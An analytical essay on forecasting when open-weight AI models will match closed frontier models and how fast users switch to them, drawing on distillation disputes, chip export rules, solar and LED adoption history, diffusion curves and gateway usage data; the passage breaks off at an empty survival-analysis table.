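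Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service in October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. At launch, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* already described it as an open-weight model, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to lead the open-weight field once Moonshot published the weights as promised. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the published model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time.

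Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3, whose weights it had published in July, scored 44. Moonshot could have sold access to the new model and left Kimi K3 as the version with public weights. It made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. Franzen reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%.

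Interconnects attributes the openness of Chinese developers mainly to their practical need for users, attention and feedback. That need weakens once a company has more customers than it can serve, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3. But other pressures favour openness. In July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly committed the country's AI industry to open source, and Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8.

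Meta's Llama models had been the best-known open-weight family, but its new flagship, Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the change as a pivot. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), Meta hoped to publish the weights of later versions.

In October, Meta introduced its strongest models and offered them only through its own service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of a weaker model (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Lambert thinks this was probably the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and places it behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the company generally keeps its most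 advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

Meta's change of policy did not noticeably lengthen the general lag, because Chinese developers already led the open-weight field, but it left fewer developers leading it. Suppose three developers can match a closed model and each has a 70% chance of releasing its weights promptly. The chance that at least one does so is 97% (1 − 0.3³) if they decide independently, but only 70% if all three follow one government's policy.

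### Models held back from the public

Closed developers also choose when to release, so the public frontier understates what they can do. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic launched it to selected partners on 7 April. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview scores 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 160 for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Anthropic may therefore have had that level of capability for 15 weeks before the public did, although the version staff used in February may have differed from the one launched.

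The measured lag is much longer when it is counted from when a developer's staff first had a private model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days after Claude Fable 5, which it had passed on the Progress Index, but 253 days after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. A figure closer to the second better reflects how far open-weight developers trail the best private models.

The trend in the measured lag breaks when closed developers change how long they hold models back before release. If they always held models back for the same length of time, every measured lag would be too short by the same amount and the trend would be unaffected. If they began to release each model two months later and nothing else changed, a four-month lag would shrink to two months without any improvement in open-weight models. When a developer releases several stored-up advances at once, the lag grows even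 if open-weight models are improving as fast as before.

In July, scaling01 argued that closed developers were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty, and that nobody would say open-weight models were catching up if Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were public. Soon after both became public, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index and beat GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Held-back models therefore explained less of the narrow gap than scaling01 supposed, though newer closed models pulled ahead again by December.

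### How much distillation explains

Open-weight developers may also learn from closed models through distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but it accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

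The distillation accusations grew during 2026. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, puts the total from Anthropic's February and June disclosures at 44.8 million exchanges or more. It attributes over 28.8 million to Alibaba and 3.4 million to Moonshot, and stresses that nobody has independently verified these counts. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

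The counts are not enough to determine how much distillation helped. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would supply 46 billion tokens. That is well under 1% of the text used in a large model's initial training, but a lot for the later stages, when the model learns to reason and use tools.

Interconnects judged in July that distillation had contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". It pointed to design changes that, by Moonshot's account, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the claims against the model.

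The timing gives them some support. By SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Chinese models trailed American ones by 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 by November. Alibaba's alleged campaign ran from April to June 2026, long after most of the narrowing. But developers may have distilled earlier without anyone noticing, and SCSP cautions that the cause can't be inferred from the narrowing alone.

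scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration instead. Chinese developers' scores on the Intelligence Index had risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, which large-scale distillation could explain. So could training aimed at well-known benchmarks, or the fact that following a leader is easier than finding the way. scaling01 did not consider the test a good one.

The best evidence that distillation matters is that two developers reportedly fell behind when it became harder. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. One source said that new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot, which then turned to Google's and Meta's models. Another partly blamed such safeguards for Z.ai missing its November target for GLM-5.5. This is compatible with Interconnects' view,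 because a method can contribute little to a model's final quality and still save its developer weeks of work.

Distillation helps open-weight models match a fixed level of performance soon after a closed model's release, but it gives them little help in overtaking the frontier, because a developer can copy a closed model's answers only after gaining access to it. Better safeguards against distillation or longer delays before release would lengthen the lag.

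### Limits on computing power

Training a model takes large numbers of advanced chips. The United States restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy, so many rent them abroad. According to Constantin, data centres outside the United States have needed a US licence since 19 November 2026 to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Moonshot is especially exposed to this rule because it trains on rented foreign chips. It has been looking for capacity in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chip makers. Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips.

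According to one of Reuters' sources, the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its overseas capacity, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would not arrive until about mid-2027. If no other open-weight developer beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by the end of June, the lag, by Raschka's count, would grow from 93 days to 302.

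Earlier warnings of this kind are a reason for caution. Lambert expected the American advantage in computing power to widen the lag, but the lag held steady. Interconnects suggests that one reason is that Chinese developers had fewer customers to serve, so they could use a larger share of their chips for training. That advantage shrinks as their models become popular. The November rule may also have a larger effect than earlier limits because it targets the rented computing capacity on which companies such as Moonshot have relied.

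### Government action on releases

A government can restrict who uses a model, or whether a developer may release it. Interconnects cites Axios reporting that US officials had considered several restrictions on use. One would have put Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, barring them from getting American technology without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. These measures would not remove weights that people had already downloaded, so at first they would barely change the worldwide lag. But an American company that obeyed a ban on Chinese models would face a longer lag. In early December, it would have had to use Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind the frontier, instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

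A Chinese rule against publishing strong models would matter much more, because it could stop the leading open-weight developers all at once. Interconnects reads Xi's commitment as a sign that Chinese officials see little danger in current models, and expects them to act if they come to see models as dangerous. That makes a rule unlikely today but more likely as models become more dangerous.

European rules give developers little reason to release their best models openly. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but Kitson notes that the exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. Governments can also delay the release of closed models. Kitson reports that the European Commission can require assessments before release. A long enough delay could let an open-weight model take the lead without improving any faster.

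### Putting breaks into a forecast

One way to allow for breaks is to use forecast errors from a record that contains some. Suppose a forecaster in 2004 had predicted the price of solar modules four years ahead, using Farmer and Lafond's drift of −0.10, volatility of 0.15 and 28 years of prices. From $3.75, the forecast for 2008 would have been about $2.50. The shortage kept the price near $3.75, so the forecast would have missed by 0.40 on the logarithmic scale. That is within one standard error, which is 0.44 by the formula with its correction for autocorrelation. This check is slightly circular, because the volatility comes from data that include the shortage. A forecaster who used that volatility and then widened the range for possible shortages would count them twice.

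This approach works less well for open-weight models, whose record covers about three years and includes neither a Chinese ban on publishing nor a complete loss of overseas chips. Ranges from fitted trend lines are even worse, because they account only for uncertainty about the line. In July, scaling01 projected with 90% confidence that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level between 7 November 2026 and 22 February 2027. If Moonshot had needed Kimi K4 to reach that level, a delay to mid-2027 would have put it about four months outside that range.

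The alternative is to state the chance of a break and forecast a second scenario in which it happens. If *q* is the probability of a break early enough to matter, then

P(match by month T) = (1 − q) × P(match by T without a break) + q × P(match by T with a break)

Suppose a closed model comes out today and a forecaster is predicting when an open-weight model will match it. If the trend holds, the median forecast is four months, the average lag Epoch AI measured in early 2026, with a 90% range of about two to eight months. If the trend breaks, the median is ten months because release cycles have grown by six months. Both forecasts use a lognormal distribution with the same proportional spread.

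To estimate *q*, the forecaster might count the events that have reduced the supply of strong open-weight models since GPT-4's release in March 2023. There were two in 3.7 years, or 0.54 a year: Meta's shift to closed flagships and the licence rule of November 2026. If such events occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.54), or 42%, over a year and 24% over six months. Most matches would come within six months, so the table uses the six-month figure, rounded to 25%.

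| Months after the closed release | Matched, without a break | Matched, with a break | Matched, 25% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1% | 38% |
| 6 | 84% | 10% | 66% |
| 9 | 98% | 40% | 83% |
| 12 | Over 99% | 68% | 92% |
| 18 | Over 99% | 93% | 98% |

Allowing for a possible break raises the median forecast only from 4 months to 4.7, but it raises the time by which a match is 90% likely from under 7 months to about 11. Breaks therefore matter much more to a buyer who needs near certainty than to one who wants the most likely date.

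The least certain number is *q*, the chance of a break within six months. With only two events, the 95% range for the yearly rate runs from 0.07 to 1.95, so *q* could be anywhere from 3% to 62%. The chance of a match within six months would then be between 82% and 38%. The choice of events is also debatable, since Meta's decision did not lengthen the general lag. The licence rule is already in force, so the forecaster has to judge how strictly officials will apply it, which can't be estimated from past rates. Anyone who expects strict enforcement should use a *q* well above 25%.

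Most of the probability that an open-weight model will overtake the frontier may come from events that break the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a long halt in closed releases next year, and that an open-weight model would take the lead in 60% of such halts but only 2% of years without one. The total probability is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 7.8%, and more than three quarters of it comes from the halt.

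## Forecasting how fast people switch

Customers may switch long after a crossover date or well before it. Compact fluorescent lamps were cheaper to own than ordinary light bulbs for decades, yet most homes didn't rely on them. Open-weight models, by contrast, came to process more than half of the text on two services for software developers before any had led a broad capability index.

Switching is slow partly because people replace lamps, cars and power plants only when these wear out or during a renovation. If building owners replace 10% of their light fittings a year, and always choose LEDs once LEDs become cheaper, LEDs will make up 41% of fittings after five years and 65% after ten. A crossing date is also an average over buyers with different costs, so some gain from switching years earlier and others years later. AI customers have less to replace, since a developer who uses a routing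 service can change models by editing a line of code.

### The logistic and Bass curves

Many analysts forecast adoption with the logistic curve, the same S-shape that others fit to performance:

share = M ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

M is now the final market share, and t₀ and k again set the midpoint and the steepness. The curve rises fastest in the middle, when there are many users to spread the word and many people left to persuade. Going from 10% to 90% of the final share takes 4.4 ÷ k years, or almost nine years if k is 0.5.

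On a logistic curve, a product with no users never gains any. The marketing scholar Frank Bass fixed this in 1969 by separating two reasons for buying. In the Bass model, the chance that a person who hasn't yet adopted the product will do so in the coming year is roughly

p + q × F

where F is the fraction of eventual users who already have it. The coefficient p covers people who adopt without regard to what others do, and q covers those who follow other users. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, a potential user has a 3% chance of adopting at launch and a 23% chance once half of the eventual users have done so. Solving for F gives

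F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^(−(p + q)t))

and the market share is M × F(t). The number of new users per year peaks after ln(q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q) years, which is six years in this example.

Neither formula contains a price. A price crossing might raise M, because more people now gain from switching, or it might raise p, because more of them try the product unprompted. The forecaster has to decide which, and by how much. Early sales aren't enough to determine M, as two invented products show. Product A has a final share of 30%, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.60. Product B has a final share of 90%, with p = 0.007 and q = 0.50.

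| Year | Share of product A | Share of product B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| 7 | 21% | 29% |
| 10 | 28% | 62% |
| 15 | 30% | 87% |

The two products stay within half a percentage point of each other for five years, a gap smaller than the error in most market surveys. While few people have adopted, growth depends almost entirely on q and on M times p, which is about 0.6 points a year for both products. The final share starts to matter only when potential adopters become scarce. Product A's yearly gains peak in the middle of year 5, when it has nearly half of its final users, and a forecaster would need data from after that peak to tell the two products apart.

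### Solar installations

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes solar power projections every year, so forecasters can check whether it learned from its errors. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA projected growth in solar capacity of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010. Actual growth ranged from 20% to 72% a year and averaged 38%. Over ten years, growth of 38% a year multiplies capacity by 25, while half that rate, 19%, multiplies it by 5.7. Greenpeace, which had reason to be optimistic about solar, also projected too little growth between 2007 and 2010.

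Later projections went wrong in a more regular way. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses Auke Hoekstra's well-known chart of the agency's main scenario, then called the New Policies Scenario. In each edition, projected yearly installations stay about constant at their current level, and the next edition repeats this from a new, higher level. The table uses approximate installation figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe and assumes flat projections, although the agency's published numbers were not perfectly flat.

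| Flat line starting in | Projected yearly installations | Actual installations four years later | Actual ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 GW | 40 GW | 2.4 |
| 2014 | 40 GW | 102 GW | 2.6 |
| 2018 | 102 GW | 239 GW | 2.3 |

By 2024 the world was installing nearly 600 GW of solar a year, almost six times the 2018 level. Each update corrected the forecast's starting level but not its slope, so the error four years out stayed about the same.

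Creutzig gives several reasons for the underestimates. Homeowners were willing to pay extra for green technology on their roofs, but the models assumed that society always picks the cheapest option. Modellers underestimated the effect of policies such as Germany's guaranteed solar prices and California's renewable targets, partly because many models represented all climate policy as a single carbon price. They also underestimated how much growing production would reduce solar costs and how much competing technologies would cost.

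Koomey infers that the agency treated policy as the main or even the only cause of solar growth, and finds this inconsistent with the experience curve. The world had about 500 GW of solar at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years, as in the agency's scenario, would raise the total fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. At the historical rate of 20% to 25% per doubling, costs would fall by 40% to 49%, yet annual installations would not rise. Koomey suspects that the agency's model contained fixed limits on the share of wind and solar power. Koomey and colleagues had found three layers of such limits in a US government model, where they held back wind power even under high carbon taxes.

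The agency responds to this kind of criticism by saying that it publishes scenarios, not forecasts. Its New Policies Scenario, succeeded in 2019 by the Stated Policies Scenario, assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and renew them when they expired. If governments do more, installations can exceed the scenario without proving it wrong. This is a fair point about any single year, since several governments did strengthen their support for solar.

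It can't account for the whole gap, though. Solar had been growing exponentially under the policies that the scenario assumed would continue, so a flat line was an odd estimate of their effect. The agency also published a scenario with much stronger climate policies. The 2018 edition of that scenario had about twice as many yearly installations by 2040 as the New Policies Scenario, or very roughly 200 GW, a level the world passed in 2022. Some users also treated the scenarios as forecasts, and climate modellers often calibrated their own scenarios to the agency's, as Creutzig notes. A reader who wants an adoption date from a scenario has to judge how likely its policies are to last.

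### How the US government forecast LED adoption

The US Department of Energy did try to predict what people would buy. In the 2016 edition of its lighting forecast, Yamada and colleagues projected that LEDs would grow from 6% of all installed lighting in 2015 to 30% in 2020, 59% in 2025 and 86% in 2035. Their model starts from the number of lights that people buy each year for new buildings, as replacements for failed lamps and during renovations. It then divides those purchases among competing technologies with a logit formula, which turns differences in cost into shares:

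share of product *j* = e^(z_j) ÷ (sum of e^z over all products)

z = β₁ × purchase cost + β₂ × yearly running cost

The β values are negative because higher costs put buyers off, and the team estimated them from past prices and sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β₁ is −0.3 and β₂ is −0.6. An LED lamp costs $8 to buy and $1 a year to run, and a halogen lamp costs $2 to buy and $4 a year to run. Both have z = −3, so each gets 50% of purchases. If the LED's price falls to $4, its z rises to −1.8 and its share to 77%. In this model, LEDs have half of purchases when the two lamps' weighted costs are equal, and they gain the rest gradually as their price falls further.

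The team then used a Bass curve to slow the predicted adoption, since shops may not stock a new product and buyers may not know about it. If the curve stood at 60%, the LED's 50% share would fall to about 30% of purchases. If owners replaced 15% of all lights that year, LEDs would gain 4.5 percentage points of the installed stock. Finally, the team applied an acceptance factor, a multiplier for qualities other than cost, and adjusted the model to match LED sales from 2010 to 2015.

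Several of these inputs are judgements. The team assumed that owners renovate 10% of fittings each year, double the rate in earlier editions. At the old rate of 5%, the owners in this section's opening example, who buy only LEDs, would have switched 23% of their fittings after five years instead of 41%. The team based the Bass curve on electronic ballasts and a slimmer type of fluorescent tube, two older products that mainly offices and factories buy. It gave LEDs a faster curve because they were already spreading faster than those products had.

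Even so, the forecast for homes, that LEDs would make up 28% of residential lights in 2020, up from 5% in 2015, was too low. In a 2020 survey by the Energy Information Administration, the department's statistical agency, 47% of households said they used LEDs for most or all of their indoor lighting, up from 4% in 2015. The 47% is a share of households, but it can be roughly converted to a share of lights. If LEDs made up 60% of the lights in the homes that used mostly LEDs and 10% in the others, they made up about 34% of all residential lights. If the figures were 80% and 20%, the total was 48%. Both estimates are above the forecast, the second by 20 points.

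Regulation doesn't explain the faster switch, because the forecasters deliberately left out the stricter efficiency standard, which the department later blocked in 2019. The household survey can't be used to score the forecast for 2025, but much of the growth that the model expected between 2020 and 2025 had already happened by 2020.

### Why compact fluorescent lamps spread slowly

Compact fluorescent lamps, a predecessor of LEDs, went on sale around 1980. Thirty years later they still made up less than a quarter of the lamps in American homes, even though they used about a quarter as much electricity as ordinary bulbs.

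In a hypothetical example, a 15-watt fluorescent lamp costs $15 and replaces a 60-watt bulb that costs 50 cents. In a home that uses it for an hour and a half a day, at 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the lamp saves about $3 a year. Over a life of 8,000 hours it saves $45 in electricity, three times its price, but the owner waits almost five years to recover the extra cost. A shop that keeps the same lamp on for twelve hours a day, at 10.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, recovers the extra cost in a little over eight months. Yamada and colleagues observe that households therefore care mostly about the purchase price, while managers of commercial buildings look at the cost over a lamp's life. Over its life, the lamp is cheaper than the bulbs it replaces for both kinds of buyer.

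Early compact fluorescent lamps had drawbacks besides their price. They gave less light than buyers expected and made colours look wrong, and many didn't work with dimmer switches. Because of these problems, they sold less than their cost alone would predict, so the department's model gives them an acceptance factor below one. The team also considered their history atypical and left it out when fitting the Bass curve for LEDs.

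In hindsight, leaving out compact fluorescents was the right decision, because including their slow spread would have lowered a forecast that was already too low. But a forecaster in 2010 had good reason to treat them as the closest precedent for LEDs, since they were the previous energy-saving bulb. The predicted speed of adoption depended mostly on the choice of precedent, and nobody could check that choice until LEDs had been on sale for several years.

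Compact fluorescents also lost users, which neither the logistic nor the Bass formula allows. The share of households that relied mainly on them fell from 32% in 2015 to 12% in 2020, as LEDs replaced them. An early lead in adoption can disappear quickly when a better product arrives, and AI models replace one another far more often than types of light bulb do.

### Why customers stayed with closed models in 2025

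OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of AI models from many companies. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) combined its records from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the spending. Open-weight models cost about a sixth as much per token and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a PhD-level science test. They are cheaper partly because anyone can host them, which creates competition. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, whereas only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5.

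To see whether price and performance could explain the difference in use, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to the models on sale in July 2025:

log(tokens) = β_P × log(price) + β_B × benchmark scores + β_O × open + error

The last coefficient, β_O, measures how much less people used an open-weight model than a closed one with the same price and scores. It ranged from −1.0 to −2.1 across versions of the equation, which means 63% to 88% less use. The estimate was less certain in versions that let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open-weight and closed models. The equation doesn't identify what caused the pattern.

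Many customers were paying more for a model with lower scores. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67%, cost $2.00, and was used far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that moving all such customers to a better and cheaper open-weight model would have cut average prices by about 70%. The same cut across the whole market for access to AI models would have saved about $25 billion in 2025. That extrapolation is weak because the data came from OpenRouter, which handled about 1% of the market or less. They also note that customers could have gotten some of the saving by moving to a newer closed model.

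The reasons they suggest fall into two groups. Some customers may have had good reasons that the data don't capture. Benchmarks can miss reliability or safety, rewriting prompts for a new model takes work, and a large supplier is easier to hold liable. Others may have lacked information. They may not have noticed the cheaper models, or may have chosen a famous brand because nobody gets blamed for choosing one. Some wrongly believed that using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors. Nagle and Yue had no data to tell these explanations apart.

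### The surge in open-weight use in 2026

For a while, open-weight models' share of use looked fixed. Tunguz (2025), summarising OpenRouter's report for that year, noted that the share had held steady while total use grew enormously, and that even very large price differences did not fully shift demand. In April 2026, the blogger whoisnnamdi wrote in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that the share had been stable at about 30% for some time and that OpenRouter called this an equilibrium.

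The equilibrium ended within months. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending. These figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic, about 3.1 quadrillion tokens over the year.

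Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a similar gateway for software that customers already use, and its traffic shifted in the same direction. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, when open-weight models accounted for less than 4% of spending. A month later, Vercel reported that their July share was 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives August shares of 56% of tokens and 14% of spending.

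Most of the change came from new work rather than from customers abandoning closed models. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion over the year. Applying the shares to those totals gives a 15-fold increase for closed models, from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, and a more than 100-fold increase for open-weight models. Much of the new work came from AI agents, which call a model many times per task and resend the accumulated instructions and results each time. By November agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 19% a year earlier. In early January agent use cost more per token than human use ($1.00 against $0.82 per million), but by November it cost much less ($0.12 against $0.41).

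This history gives some support to one explanation that Nagle and Yue could not test, that earlier benchmarks missed an ability customers cared about. OpenRouter says that in early 2026 only a few companies had models that worked well as agents, and that open-weight use took off once open-weight models could do so too. Brand loyalty and misunderstandings about data would probably have faded more slowly than open-weight use rose. The effort of switching may still matter, because a developer starting a new project has no old prompts to rewrite, and use of closed models kept growing among their existing users.

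The price gap between closed and open-weight models is much smaller for models of similar ability than it is on average. If closed models account for 74% of spending on OpenRouter but 22% of tokens, a closed token costs about ten times as much as an open-weight one on average. But customers often choose the cheapest open-weight models. On Vercel's gateway in July, DeepSeek's small V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of all tokens. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the strongest models by list price. In September, the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on the Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. List prices can still overstate the saving if an open-weight model needs more tokens per task.

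No public figure covers the whole market. Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter's customers probably favour open-weight models more than average, because they chose a service designed for trying alternatives. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and no gateway's data include people who run models on their own machines. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone. That is about 280 trillion a week, more than OpenRouter's total. Amazon and Microsoft also host open-weight models but do not publish a breakdown.

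### Forecasting the open-weight share

Vercel's monthly figures allow a small test of the logistic curve. A forecaster at the end of June had two points, 11% in April and 29% in June. A logistic curve can pass through both for any final share above 29%, so the forecaster had to choose the final share.

| Assumed final share | July | August | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 38% | 40% |
| 60% | 39% | 48% | 59% |
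| 100% | 43% | 57% | 94% |
| Actual | 36% | 56% | – |

In July the curve with a 40% ceiling was the closest, and growth already seemed to be slowing. A month later the curve with no ceiling below 100% was the closest, so a forecaster who had refitted the curve in July would have abandoned the assumption that turned out better in August. OpenRouter's data were no easier to use. A smooth logistic curve from its December share to its early November share would have given about 46% in early April, when the actual share was about 30%.

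An adoption date can depend even more on the unit of measurement than on the choice of curve. Open-weight models passed half of Vercel's tokens in August, but their share of spending that month was 14%. Token share can help a buyer judge whether other firms trust open-weight models for large volumes of work. Spending is the better measure to forecast for an investor in a closed developer, and closed models were still far ahead on spending in the latest figures from both gateways.

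## A worked forecast for one capability level

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. This section forecasts when an open-weight model will reach 368. Later closed releases don't affect the forecast because the target is fixed.

The forecast counts from the day Claude Fable 5.2 went on sale. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, dates the model to November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that it was on a leaderboard by 10 November. Counting from 5 November therefore makes every date below accurate to within about five days. By 3 December, 28 days had passed.

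### The wait for a named model is longer than the quoted lag

Adding the latest lag to the release date nearly always gives too early a date. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out, so this method gives 8 January 2027 for a 5 November release.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Raschka's figures imply that it scored at least 323 and less than 337. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it when the weights came out on 4 November, so open-weight developers needed 148 days to match Claude Fable 5, whereas the 64-day figure counts from 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1.

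The difference is built into the method. A quoted lag is the time since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the new open-weight model. Any closed leader that scored lower came out earlier, so its wait was longer than the quoted lag. The wait equals the lag only when the scores tie. Claude Fable 5.1 may be such a tie. If it scored exactly 337, its wait was 64 days, and if it scored more, it was still unmatched on 3 December.

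The Progress Index is too new to have a published list of past waits, so the table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI lists every closed model that took the lead, starting with GPT-4, with data to 1 September 2026. Each wait ends when an open-weight model first matches or exceeds the closed model's score.

| Closed leader | Released | Score | First open-weight match | Weights out | Wait in days |
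|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 497 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 145 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 105 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | DeepSeek V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 189 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 |
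| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 116 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 286 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 243 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 182 |
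| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3 | 27 Jul 2026 | 251 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 27 Jul 2026 | 228 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 27 Jul 2026 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 Sep 2026 | – | 180 so far |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | None by 1 Sep 2026 | – | 131 so far |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | None by 1 Sep 2026 | – | 84 so far |

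Two dates depend on whether we count from a model's announcement or from the release of its weights. Epoch AI dates Kimi K3 to 16 July, the day scaling01 gives for its announcement, but Raschka's 95-day lag behind GPT-5.5 implies that the weights came out on 27 July. Microsoft announced Phi-4, which also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two weeks before DeepSeek V3, but didn't put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, until January 2025.

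Kimi K3 repeats the pattern of Claude Fable 5. On Epoch AI's scores, it was 144 days behind GPT-5.4 Pro when its weights came out, while the three leaders it had just passed had been out for 172, 228 and 251 days. The data also don't show open-weight developers catching up faster. The median time to catch up was about 138 days for leaders released in 2024 and 231 days for those released in 2025.

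### Keeping the unfinished waits

Three of the 18 waits had not ended by 1 September. Dropping them would discard the knowledge that GPT-5.4 Pro went at least 180 days without a match, and treating them as finished would invent matches that never happened. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and in 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution. At each wait length where a match occurred, the analyst takes the share of models still waiting that did not get matched on that day, and multiplies these shares together:

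S(t) = product, over every match up to day *t*, of (1 − matches that day ÷ models still waiting)

S(t) is the estimated chance that a leader is still unmatched after *t* days. A leader with no match yet stays in the count of unmatched models until its last observed day, and is then removed without being recorded as matched.

On day 71, the first of the 18 models was matched, so S fell to 17/18, or 94.4%. Claude Fable 5 left the count on day 84, still unmatched. On day 105, one of the remaining 16 models was matched, so S fell to 94.4% × 15/16 = 88.5%.

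| Day | Models still waiting | Share unmatched afterwards |
|---|---|---|
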